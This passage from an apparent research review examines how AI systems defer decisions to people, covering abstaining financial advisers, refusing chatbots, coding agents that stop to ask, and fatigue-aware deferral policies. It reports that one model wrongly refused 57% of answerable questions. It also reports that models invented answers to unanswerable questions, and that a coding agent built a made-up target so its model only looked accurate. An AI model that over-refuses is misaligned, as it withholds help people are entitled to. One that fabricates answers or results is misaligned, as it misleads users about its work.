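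The closest evidence on officers supports the prevalence effect. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, gave people photo IDs to check, of which 10%, 50% or 90% were fake. People made more errors on whichever type of ID was rare, real or fake, which is the reverse of the galaxy result. Professionals showed the same pattern. In the second experiment, which had 704 participants, they included bar staff and people in security jobs such as border patrol. However, the size of the shift depended on feedback, which matters at a border desk because officers rarely learn the truth about every traveller.

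Officers may learn mostly about one kind of mistake. A genuine traveller whom they stop can usually prove who she is, but they are unlikely to find out that they let an impostor through. They also know from experience that most travellers are genuine. Both of these should make them more willing to accept a face as a match, so missed impostors are probably the greater risk, unless the deferral itself makes officers suspect that half of these travellers are impostors.

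Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the deferred cases may be unevenly distributed. That could help someone who distrusts a long run of correct answers. But if knowing how rare targets are makes people miss more of them, an officer told that nearly all deferred pairs are genuine might delay fewer travellers and let through more impostors.

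## Language models that withhold advice or hand a decision back

People usually put questions to a language model, an AI system that generates text, because they want help, whereas people who sort deferred faces or galaxies have been given that job. If the model withholds an answer, the question goes back to someone who may already have been unsure of it. In an experiment on financial decisions, withholding some advice made people who saw themselves as experts more likely to accept the rest, but tended to make others less likely to do so. Chatbots that refuse questions tend to displease people, while AI agents that stop to ask their users often need something that only the user can supply.

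### Withholding financial advice at random

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment, in which the researchers set their main hypotheses before collecting the data. They recruited 600 people online and analysed data from the 455 who passed their checks. Each participant made eight personal finance decisions, such as how to invest $5,000 for three to five years. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good and the rest clearly worse. Participants chose an option, read the AI's response and then gave a final answer. They never found out whether they were right.

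The AI gave 213 participants advice on all eight decisions. For the other 242, it withheld advice on two decisions, always between the third and the sixth, and the screen showed only "No advice available." This was abstention rather than deferral, because participants made every decision themselves. On the last two decisions, everyone received advice that differed from their first answer, and the researchers measured acceptance, meaning how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

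A real system would withhold advice when it was unsure, or when the person seemed likely to do well without it. Its remaining advice would then be better on average, and people might accept more of it for that reason alone. Wolczynski and colleagues avoided this by choosing the two decisions at random and having the AI recommend one of the two good options whenever it gave advice. Any difference in acceptance therefore had to come from how people responded to the arrangement, not the quality of the advice.

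However, this meant giving participants an inaccurate account of how the AI worked. One group read that the AI offered recommendations "only when they would be highly valuable to you", and that these recommendations were high-confidence. The other group read an equally favourable description of an AI that advises on every decision. The experiment therefore tested abstention together with a flattering explanation of it, and people might react differently to a tool that withholds advice without giving a reason.

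### Opposite effects on two groups

The researchers classed 115 participants as experts because these participants rated themselves highly on three statements, such as "I am able to recognize a good financial investment." The figures for acceptance and confidence come from the last two decisions.

| | Advice on every decision | Advice sometimes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts: advice accepted | 38.2% | 53.3% |
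| Others: advice accepted | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Self-rated experts: cognitive burden (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Others: cognitive burden (1–5) | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| Self-rated experts: confidence in the advice (0–100) | 77.7 | 76.5 |
| Others: confidence in the advice (0–100) | 69.1 | 65.4 |

Abstention raised acceptance by 15 percentage points among the self-rated experts and lowered it by five among the others. The data support the preregistered hypothesis that the effect would be more positive for the experts (p = 0.016). The five-point fall among the others, taken alone, could easily be chance. Across the whole sample, acceptance works out to about 64% with or without abstention, so a study that ignored self-rated expertise would have found no effect.

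The result depends somewhat on who counts as an expert. When Wolczynski and colleagues lowered the cut-off to count more people as experts, the gap between the two groups' responses shrank and was no longer statistically reliable. The gap grew when they raised the cut-off, but the strictest cut-off left only 30 experts.

These people were far more confident than everyone else but not much better at the task. Before seeing any advice, they chose a good option on about 75% of the first six decisions, compared with 73% for everyone else. When the researchers grouped people by accuracy instead of self-rating, they found no sign that accuracy changed the effect of abstention. The effect seems to depend on people's belief in their own skill. The experiment didn't test doctors or financial advisers, who often have that belief but also have real expertise.

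### Cognitive burden

Wolczynski and colleagues think the explanation is cognitive burden, the mental effort of weighing the AI's advice against one's own judgement. The AI's responses were typically 150 to 250 words long. Someone who already feels sure of an answer has to read all that and decide whether to change their mind, so an occasional "No advice available" may be a relief, but the same message takes help away from someone who feels lost.

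At the end of the experiment, participants rated their burden on a five-point scale, using statements such as "It was difficult to assess when to rely on the AI." Abstention lowered the burden by half a point for self-rated experts and did not change it for the others. This difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.024).

It is less clear that lower burden caused the higher acceptance. The researchers' mediation analysis attributes only 2.3 of the about 15 percentage points of extra acceptance among the experts to lower burden (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 6.2). They also report that abstention had almost no effect on acceptance except through burden. But their model assumed that this remaining effect was the same for experts and others. Since the overall effects on the two groups cancel out, the model could estimate a remaining effect near zero even if something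 other than burden had raised acceptance among the experts.

The timing of the burden ratings is also a problem, as it was for self-efficacy in Hemmer and colleagues' study. Participants rated their burden after finishing the task, so those who had rejected a lot of advice may have remembered it as harder to deal with. Wolczynski and colleagues accept that their data are consistent with the burden explanation but don't demonstrate it.

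Disagreement might be part of the explanation. On two of the middle decisions, the AI that always gave advice recommended the other good option to people who had already chosen a good one. Its users therefore encountered about three disagreements in the first six decisions, compared with one for users of the AI that abstained. Confident people may well tire of an adviser that keeps disagreeing with their good answers. The researchers found no sign that experts who encountered more disagreements accepted less advice later, but they checked only 55 people. A control group whose AI confirmed good answers would be a better test.

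### Change over repeated decisions

The researchers tracked how acceptance changed over time on decisions where self-rated experts had first chosen a bad option and would benefit from accepting the advice. Before the AI withheld any advice, experts in the abstention group accepted it 61% of the time, and those who always received advice accepted it 57% of the time. Afterwards, the abstention group accepted it 67% of the time and the other group 41%. Abstention therefore seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance rather than caused a rise.

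This result would be useful if it holds up, because Wolczynski and colleagues cite studies in which experienced professionals gradually stopped paying attention to AI advice. But it was not one of the three main hypotheses, and it is based on 182 answers. The decline among experts who always received advice could be chance (p = 0.08), although the gap between the groups afterwards is harder to dismiss as chance (p = 0.013).

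The researchers describe their findings on accuracy as exploratory. On the last two decisions, 87% of the self-rated experts' final answers were good with abstention and 78% without it, but six points of that nine-point gap existed before the experts saw the advice. Among the other participants, final accuracy was lower with abstention (85%) than without it (90%).

Withholding advice also did direct harm, since all of the advice was good. Across all eight decisions, self-rated experts chose a good final option about 85% of the time with abstention and 84% without it. The other participants' rate was about five percentage points lower with abstention than without it. A system that mostly withheld bad advice would presumably do better for both groups.

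Acceptance measures reliance rather than trust. The closest measure of trust in these results is people's confidence in the AI's recommendations, and the researchers found no reliable effect on it. Self-rated experts accepted much more advice under abstention but reported slightly less confidence in it. These results therefore don't contradict the face-matching study by Salehi and colleagues, in which trust fell at higher deferral rates.

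### Models that express doubt

A model can give an answer and add that it may be wrong, instead of withholding the answer. A 2024 study by Kim and colleagues found that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less confident in a language model and less likely to rely on it (cited in Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*).

Whether a warning helps depends on which answers carry it. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a warning makes people reject a quarter of the answers that carry it. If every answer has a warning, people reject 20 right answers and 5 wrong ones. If only 20 answers have one, and 12 of those are wrong, people reject 2 right answers and 3 wrong ones. Even then, people benefit only if they can find a better answer themselves.

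The evidence on how well this works is mixed. Wolczynski and colleagues cite Kim's study as showing that expressions of doubt can reduce overreliance. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier work in which hedging lowered people's confidence and acceptance without making them more accurate. It also describes an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues showed people a confidence score for each recommendation. People sensibly accepted more of the high-confidence recommendations. But their decisions didn't improve because they struggled with the same cases as the AI, a limit the camera-trap system also faced.

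### Models that refuse

Early research on refusals mostly concerned requests that models decline for safety reasons. According to Nahar and colleagues, Wester and colleagues found in 2024 that brief refusals frustrated people more than more informative ones did. In 2025, Zheng and colleagues found that explanations made refusals more acceptable, though people still preferred the model to comply. They may have believed that the model could help but chose not to, so they might react differently to a model that lacks the information to answer.

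Nahar and colleagues tested AI refusals with 599 people, who each rated 18 responses to questions on subjects such as health and law. Some responses were true, and others were hallucinations, plausible but false answers that the researchers had generated on purpose. Some groups also saw a few refusals or many, while others saw none. A refusal read "I'm unable to answer that question", and for some groups it included the explanation that the AI had found too little or conflicting information.

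People were most satisfied with true answers, but they were more satisfied with hallucinations than with refusals, even though they rated the hallucinations as less accurate than the true answers. Explaining refusals made people more satisfied only when refusals were rare. People with a strong need for definite answers rated the refusing systems worse overall. Like the financial experiment, this suggests that the same policy can suit some users and not others.

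Models that admitted ignorance on some questions did not gain credibility when they answered others. Participants rated the answers of systems that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of a system that always answered. In the financial experiment, people were no more confident in an AI's advice if they believed it advised them only when it had valuable advice to give. The implied truth effect, in which warnings on some headlines made the others seem more accurate, doesn't appear to apply to these systems.

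User satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether a refusal would have served someone better. Nahar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an AI invented answers to 52% of the unanswerable questions people asked it, and people accepted more than half of those answers. Training a model to please its users may therefore teach it to guess. But rewarding refusals too strongly can make a model refuse questions that have answers. In one test that Nahar and colleagues also describe, an older model, Llama 3.1, had the lowest rate of hallucination among the answers it gave, but it wrongly refused 57% of the answerable questions.

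### Agents that stop to ask

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code or booking a flight. An agent that carries out most steps itself and asks its user about a few is deferring in the full sense, because the user never decides the other steps.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between late 2025 and early 2026. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to a summary of the study on CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*.

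Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The most common reasons for stopping were as follows:

| Reason the agent stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
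| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Most of these stops differ from a deferred face or X-ray. A radiologist may be no better than the AI at judging an unclear scan, but a user knows best which of two designs they want or what they meant by a vague request. The user's probability of error is close to zero, so under the basic condition for deferral, the question is worth asking unless the interruption is worse than the risk of guessing wrong. The figures are approximate because Claude itself sorted the stops into categories.

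Users changed how they supervised Claude Code as they gained experience. By default, the agent asks for permission before each action, but users can turn on automatic approval for all actions. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that new users check each step beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, since someone who approves every action has less need to interrupt. However, experienced users may also have been giving the agent harder tasks.

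### Involving people at every step

An agent that asks its user about every step lets the user correct any mistake, but also spoil steps that were already right. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) reports an experiment in which 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as setting alarms, paying a credit card bill and arranging a trip. The agent wrote a plan and carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both and some could do neither.

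Being involved had no significant effect on any of four questionnaire measures of trust. It also didn't help people tell good plans from bad ones. On the three tasks with flawed plans, most people trusted the plan whether or not they could edit it.

The effects on performance depended on whether the agent had made a mistake that people could fix. On the Japan trip task, the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. It completed the task correctly 6% of the time by itself, compared with 23% when people could also check its actions. On the alarm task, the original plan was perfect, and letting people edit it lowered the success rate from 95% to 75% when the agent carried out the plan alone. Over all six tasks, the success rate was 54% when people weren't involved and 56% when they were involved at both stages, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Full involvement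 also made the work more demanding.

People who reviewed everything fixed some errors and introduced others, as in the face-matching experiments. An agent that asked only about the Japanese itinerary would have kept much of the benefit without putting the alarm at risk, provided it could identify which step was doubtful. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which was already old in 2025. A current agent would probably make fewer mistakes, so reviewers would have fewer errors to correct and more chances to introduce new ones.

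Agents don't always ask when they should. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals use a coding agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data didn't record who had left. When given the task in a single prompt, the agent made up a substitute for the missing information from the same data it then used to make predictions, so the model looked accurate but its accuracy showed nothing about who would leave. Of the 15 participants who submitted a trained model, 11 had this flaw in their work. If the agent had asked how to define leaving, participants might have noticed the problem, though only those who understood the answer would have benefited.

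### What usage logs can't show about trust

The rise in automatic approval doesn't necessarily show growing trust, because logs record only what people do. Anthropic suggests that users do gradually build up trust in the agent, but the logs can't confirm what users believe. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) makes the same point about records of conversations, which leave people's private beliefs largely unobserved. Someone might turn on automatic approval because they trust the agent, or because they are tired of clicking a button. An interruption could mean that the user distrusts the agent, or that they have learned when it needs a hint.

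In the study by Ma and colleagues, people's stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed in the work. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults, who often wanted an agent to do much of a task while they kept oversight or the final say. A user with that preference might turn on automatic approval but watch closely, which would look like high trust in one part of the log and low trust in another.

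Users may not even have changed their behaviour, because the people with 750 sessions are those who kept using the product. If 20 of 100 new users approve everything automatically and 50 of the other 80 stop using the agent, the share who approve everything rises from 20% to 40%, although nobody has changed their habits. Anthropic also notes that the number of users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, that the product kept improving and that its default settings push new users towards approving each step.

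The effect of the agent's questions is even harder to isolate, because nobody varied how often it asked them. It asked more on complex tasks, which also go wrong more often and may attract more experienced users. If people who were asked many questions trusted the agent less, the difficulty of their work could be the reason. To find out, a company would have to make the agent ask more readily for some randomly chosen users, give them and the rest similar tasks, and ask both groups how much they trust it.

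## Setting a deferral policy when people respond to it

Standard deferral rules treat a person's accuracy on a case as fixed. Several of the experiments suggest that accuracy changes with the mix of cases, the message that accompanies them and perhaps the deferral rate. Designers therefore have to account for how people will respond to a policy when choosing it. Researchers have begun to develop methods for this, but have tested only some of them with live participants.

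### Accuracy that depends on the policy

To allow for people's responses in the basic condition for deferral, write the person's probability of error on case x as e_P(x, π), where π is the whole policy, including the deferral rate, the mix of cases and the message. If a review costs k, the total cost is then

cost(π) = sum of e_AI(x) over the cases the AI keeps + sum of [e_P(x, π) + k] over the cases it defers

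The designer can no longer decide each case separately, because deferring one more case may change the person's accuracy on all the others they review. An extra deferral is worthwhile only if the gain on that case is larger than any harm to the other reviews.

In the three-band example, deferring band C gave a joint accuracy of 94.95%, and deferring B as well raised it to 95.7%. Suppose the 150 extra reviews tire people and make them five percentage points less accurate on both bands. The reviews of B then prevent no errors, people make 2.5 more errors in C, and joint accuracy falls to 94.7%.

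| Deferred | Change in the person's accuracy | Errors | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | None | 50.5 | 94.95% |
| B and C | None | 43 | 95.7% |
| B and C | −5 points (tiredness) | 53 | 94.7% |
| C and a third of B | −1.7 points (tiredness) | 49.7 | 95.0% |
| C | +3.5 points (message) | 48.75 | 95.1% |
| B and C | −1.5 points (tiredness and message) | 46 | 95.4% |

A drop of 3.75 points would cancel the benefit of deferring B. If each review carries a penalty of 0.02, a drop of 2.25 points would be enough.

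Under the assumption in the fourth row, accuracy falls steadily with each review after the first 50, and the best policy is to defer C and 50 of the 150 cases in B. A rule that compared error rates case by case would never defer only part of B, because it would compare the same rates for every case in B.

The last two rows add a message that makes people 3.5 points more accurate, the size of the effect in the camera-trap experiment. If the effects of the message and tiredness are additive, deferring both bands becomes the better choice again. The best deferral rate can depend on the message, so a designer who picks the rate before the wording may get both wrong.

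### Five ways to check facts

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) developed a way to use a single round of data to predict how people will perform under many different policies. They tried it on a fact-checking task in which people recruited online judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants had help from GPT-4o, a language model that had no web access in this experiment, and the researchers converted its output into calibrated probabilities.

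In the first round, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability. They could search the web, and they learned the right answer after each statement. They earned 35 cents for every correct answer and had a chance of winning another $20, so they had more reason to try hard than people in many of the earlier experiments.

From their answers, the researchers estimated V(x), the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing that the AI gives it a probability x of being true. If the AI decided alone, it would answer "true" when x is above 0.5 and "false" when it is below, and would be right with probability max(x, 1 − x). The system should therefore defer when

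V(x) > max(x, 1 − x)

At x = 0.5, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. When x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, the AI did better alone. The best policy let the AI decide those statements and deferred the rest, about 45% of the total, to people.

V can also be used to decide whether to show people the AI's probability on the deferred statements. Suppose the AI rates half of them at 0.4 and half at 0.6. Showing people the exact figure each time is better than telling them only the average, 0.5, if their average accuracy at 0.4 and 0.6 is higher than their accuracy at 0.5. This holds everywhere if V is convex (its graph curves upwards), and the data were consistent with that. But the curve was nearly flat over the deferred range, so the researchers predicted that showing the probability would add only 0.3 points.

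In the second round, 2,000 new people each judged eight statements under each of five arrangements. The table also shows results for the AI alone for comparison. Times are averages over all statements, with those the AI decided counted as zero.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Person's time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| AI's probability shown on every statement | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
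| One of three probabilities shown on every statement | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | None |
| Deferral, AI's probability hidden | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| Deferral, AI's probability shown | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Deferring some statements to people was 2.6 points more accurate than giving them advice on every statement, and it took less than half as much of their time. Showing the AI's probability on deferred statements made no detectable difference. Showing the prediction did harm in the camera-trap experiment, but people there saw a definite answer that was wrong half the time. A fact-checker who sees "57% likely to be true" still has good reason to assess the statement independently.

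In the fact-checking study, people still learned what share of the deferred statements were true when the AI's probability was hidden. Participants in the galaxy study had no such information about the mix of cases deferred to them, so the fact-checking result doesn't show that designers can safely tell people nothing.

### Effort and the use of advice

People put in less effort when the AI seemed sure. They spent about 40% less time on a statement that the AI rated as certainly true than on one it gave a 0.5 probability of being true. The researchers estimate that the reduced effort did little damage overall. The damage was greatest on statements that the AI considered probably false, where people's own judgement became about 2.7 points less accurate.

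The larger problem was that people trusted their own judgement too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimated that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points when people saw the AI's probability on every statement. Correcting their tendency to give the AI's information too little weight would have added only 0.1 points.

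Professionals may make different mistakes. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the abstract of an earlier study of radiologists, which shares two authors with the fact-checking study. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and didn't account for the overlap between the two. The recommendation was still much the same, to give each case either to a person or to the AI, but rarely to a person with AI assistance.

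### How far the predictions can be trusted

Results from the first round predicted accuracy in the second to within 1.6 percentage points for every arrangement, better than predictions based on people's unaided accuracy. For statements the AI rated as likely false, unaided accuracy would have predicted 61% accuracy with the three-probability display, but people reached 73%.

However, the method allows for only some of the ways people respond to a policy. It assumes that accuracy depends on the probability a person is given, not on the wording of the message or the number of cases already judged. Everyone judged eight statements under each arrangement, so a higher deferral rate never meant more work. The method would not detect the five-point drop from tiredness in the three-band example.

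The best policy also depends on how accurate the AI is. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for a leading mid-2026 model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, which was right on 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements. The best policy would defer 13.9% of the statements, but this would improve on the AI alone by less than half a percentage point. With so small a gain, even a small cost per review could make deferral not worth it.

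That forecast used only the original participants' answers. It also depends on the database's labels. When the researchers checked 20 of the newer model's apparent errors, they judged that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels.

### Methods that model the person

Tiredness is the focus of Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Their system keeps count of how many cases a person has decided and takes this into account before deferring another. It assumes that people improve during a short warm-up and then get worse. The decline follows the curve

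accuracy = lowest + (peak − lowest) / (1 + exp(s(n − m)))

where n is the number of cases decided so far, m is the point halfway down and s is the steepness. In one of their examples, a person peaks at 100% and eventually sinks to 70%. In a session of 200 cases, this person would be down to 85% after deciding 75.

The system learns by trial and error which cases to defer, within upper and lower limits on the deferral rate. It might defer a hard case early in the session but decide an equally hard one itself at the end, when the person is tired. According to Zhang and colleagues, it beat earlier methods at every level of coverage they tested, including with patterns of tiredness that were not in its training.

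All of their reviewers were simulated and followed curves of this kind. The results show that the method can exploit such a pattern, but they don't show that real reviewers follow it. The simulation also assumed that each reviewer was equally accurate on every case at a given moment, and that easy cases were as tiring as hard ones. Neither assumption seems likely to hold for radiologists.

Mou and colleagues' system estimates a person's current reliability from their recent record of right and wrong answers, rather than from a curve chosen in advance, and uses that estimate in deciding whether to defer. This could detect a recovery after lunch as well as a decline. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy women correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning.

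The reviewers in their tests were also simulated, but on one task their accuracy followed curves from real people who had labelled photographs. Mou and colleagues found nine labellers whose accuracy had dropped by more than ten points between the first and second halves of a session, even though they had passed attention checks. Because the researchers selected these labellers for their decline, the sample provides little evidence of how common such declines are.

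This method requires knowing whether the person's answers were right, which a border agency often can't determine. It also learns only from the cases it defers. If a reviewer makes a few mistakes and the system stops deferring to them, it can't detect whether their accuracy has recovered, so it would probably need to send them an occasional case as a check.

The selective disclosure method of Giacchetta and colleagues estimates how much a piece of information would help with a given case:

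value of information = probability of error without it − probability of error with it

The system shows the information when this value is positive and high enough to stay within a limit on how often the system may show it. The researchers estimate the value by having some people judge a case with the information and others judge the same case without it.

Bad estimates can make the policy worse than never showing the information, but only by a limited amount. If the typical (root-mean-square) error in the estimates is 0.1 and the system shows the information on a quarter of cases, the error rate can rise by at most √0.25 × 0.1 = 0.05, or five percentage points. This limit rules out very large harm, but it is still larger than most of the gains in these experiments.

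Selective disclosure has the advantage of having been tested on people. Two studies compared letting the policy choose when to show a model's prediction with letting people choose for themselves. People did better, or about as well, when the policy chose. They seemed less inclined to follow a prediction that appeared automatically than one they had asked for, which may have limited the policy's benefit. The method assumes that earlier decisions don't affect later ones, so it can't account for tiredness or the effect of a long run of similar cases.

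A more ambitious method chooses the message and the deferrals together. In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) train a system on records of how people responded to different presentations of an AI's output. The system learns to predict the result of each combination of deferral, message and formula for merging the person's answer with the AI's. If reviews later become more expensive or harder to get, for example because specialists are busy, the system can choose a new policy without retraining. However, it can't learn much about messages that are missing from the records.

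The researchers tested the system using a simulator fitted to real people's responses, recorded decisions by radiologists, and a house-price task. It performed at least as well as the alternatives, but they did not report testing the policies it chose with new reviewers.

| Method | What it estimates about people | Who it was tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking method | Accuracy at each AI probability shown | Live people |
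| Fatigue-aware deferral | Accuracy after a given number of cases | Simulated people |
| Deferral under drift | Current accuracy, from recent answers | Simulated people, some based on real accuracy records |
| Selective disclosure | Reduction in errors from showing information | Simulated people, recorded answers and live people |
| Joint choice of deferral and message | Response to each presentation | Simulated people and recorded decisions |

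The methods that model tiredness have been tested only on simulated people, so a designer who expects reviewers to tire will have to measure the effect directly.

### Deferral or guidance

Some researchers think deferral is the wrong arrangement for difficult, high-stakes decisions. In *Learning to Guide Human Decision Makers with Vision-Language Models*, Banerjee, Teso and colleagues (2024) call it inadequate to give the safer decisions to a machine and leave the rest to an expert.

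Three of the same researchers raised two objections to deferral in an earlier paper, *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models* (Banerjee, Teso and Passerini, 2023). They argue that anchoring may lead experts to rely too much on the decisions the machine makes, and that experts get no help with the cases it defers, which are often the hardest.

In "learning to guide", a proposed alternative to deferral, the machine writes guidance but doesn't suggest a decision, and the expert decides every case. For a chest X-ray, the guidance might describe visible signs that bear on the diagnosis without naming it.

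The fact-checking study bears on both objections, though it wasn't written as a reply. Its participants tended to rely on the AI too little rather than too much. Under deferral, they didn't review the statements on which the AI was confident, so they couldn't anchor on those answers or overrule them. On the objection that deferral leaves people without help, accuracy was only 0.2 points higher when participants saw the AI's probability on deferred statements, a difference that could easily be chance.

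Guidance also loses the main benefit of deferral, because a person has to decide every case. In the fact-checking experiment, people would have had to do more than twice as much work. Accuracy would also have been lower if they had ignored good guidance as often as they ignored confident probabilities.

A probability near 50% gives a radiologist little help, but guidance that points to a faint shadow at the edge of the lung might tell them something new. Agarwal and colleagues didn't test explanations, though they cite two studies in which explanations had little overall effect on accuracy. Clinicians might also overlook a sign that the guidance left out, just as they missed more treatments when a tool withheld a prediction.

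The evidence for guidance is at an early stage. The 2023 paper describes its results on a medical diagnosis task as preliminary. *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* (2026) uses a statistical method for controlling errors to produce more structured guidance and reports better decisions in a simulated scenario.

The two approaches can also be combined, with a system deciding the clear cases and writing guidance on those it defers. To test whether the guidance helps, researchers could give the same deferred cases to three groups of experts, one with guidance, one with the AI's probability and one with neither. If guidance helped, that would be a reason to add it to deferral, but not to have people decide the clear cases as well.

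### When a person must decide

If the law requires a person to make every final decision of a certain kind, the AI can't decide even the clear cases, so the remaining options are advice, abstention and guidance. Salehi and colleagues had a partial restriction like this in mind for security screening.

A requirement for human oversight may be less restrictive and could allow deferral if someone can monitor and reverse the system's decisions, as the officer who watches the ePassport gates can to some extent. Whether that is enough depends on the wording of the law, so a designer needs legal advice before running a pilot.

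In the fact-checking experiment, requiring a person to decide every statement would have lowered accuracy from 74.9% to about 72.4%. Under that requirement, the best option was to show the AI's assessment every time, and accuracy was then more than three points higher than for people working without AI. Showing one of only three probabilities worked equally well, so the labels "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true" might be enough, though the researchers showed people numbers rather than words.

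### A procedure for choosing the policy

The designer should begin by deciding how much weight to give each kind of error and the burden of a review. This is a matter of judgement, because no experiment can determine how many delayed travellers are as bad as one missed impostor. The evidence shows that treating all errors alike can hide harm, as when clinicians' accuracy recovered but they missed more treatments. It is sensible to write the weights down before seeing any results, so that nobody can adjust them to favour a policy they already like.

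The next step is to measure people's accuracy on the deferred cases, and the evidence for this step is strong. The fact-checkers were right on 73.5% of all statements but only 62% of those the AI was least certain about. The measurement requires cases with known answers, and a comparison group should judge the same cases without knowing about the AI.

A designer needs about 900 answers under each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in reviewers' accuracy from 85% to 80%, or more if some reviewers are much better than others. At a deferral rate of 5%, 900 deferrals require 18,000 cases.

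The designer can then pilot several deferral rates and messages. For example, four groups of reviewers could receive 5% or 20% of cases, with or without a note that the AI was unsure. The galaxy and camera-trap experiments support testing the mix and the message, but the evidence on deferral rates is weaker, and which rates to try is a judgement call. Each group should stay on one policy rather than switch between cases, because tiredness and expectations carry over. Each pilot needs to last as long as a normal shift.

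During the pilot and afterwards, the organisation should record errors separately for each kind of case, which both the galaxy and clinical results support. It is also worth tracking workload and trust with short questionnaires, and recording how often people follow the AI when they see its answer. This advice rests more on judgement, because the experiments show that workload and trust can change but not that monitoring them improves decisions.

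People should also check a random sample of the cases that the AI keeps. When the AI defers only band C in the three-band example, 38 of the 50.5 errors are on cases that nobody reviews. However, if reviewers receive the sampled cases along with the deferred ones, the sample changes the mix of cases they see.

The policy will need retuning when the AI, the cases or the reviewers change, though how often is a matter of judgement. For example, in the fact-checking forecast, a better AI lowered the best deferral rate from about 45% to 14%.

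Retuning can also keep switching the system between the same two policies. Suppose the system defers only band C, and tests show that reviewers would be right on 85% of band B. It starts deferring B, the reviewers tire, and their accuracy there falls to 80%, no better than the AI's. The system stops deferring B, the reviewers recover, and the next test shows 85% again. The designer can avoid this by comparing the total cost of each policy, measured while that policy was running, instead of using accuracy under one policy to choose another.
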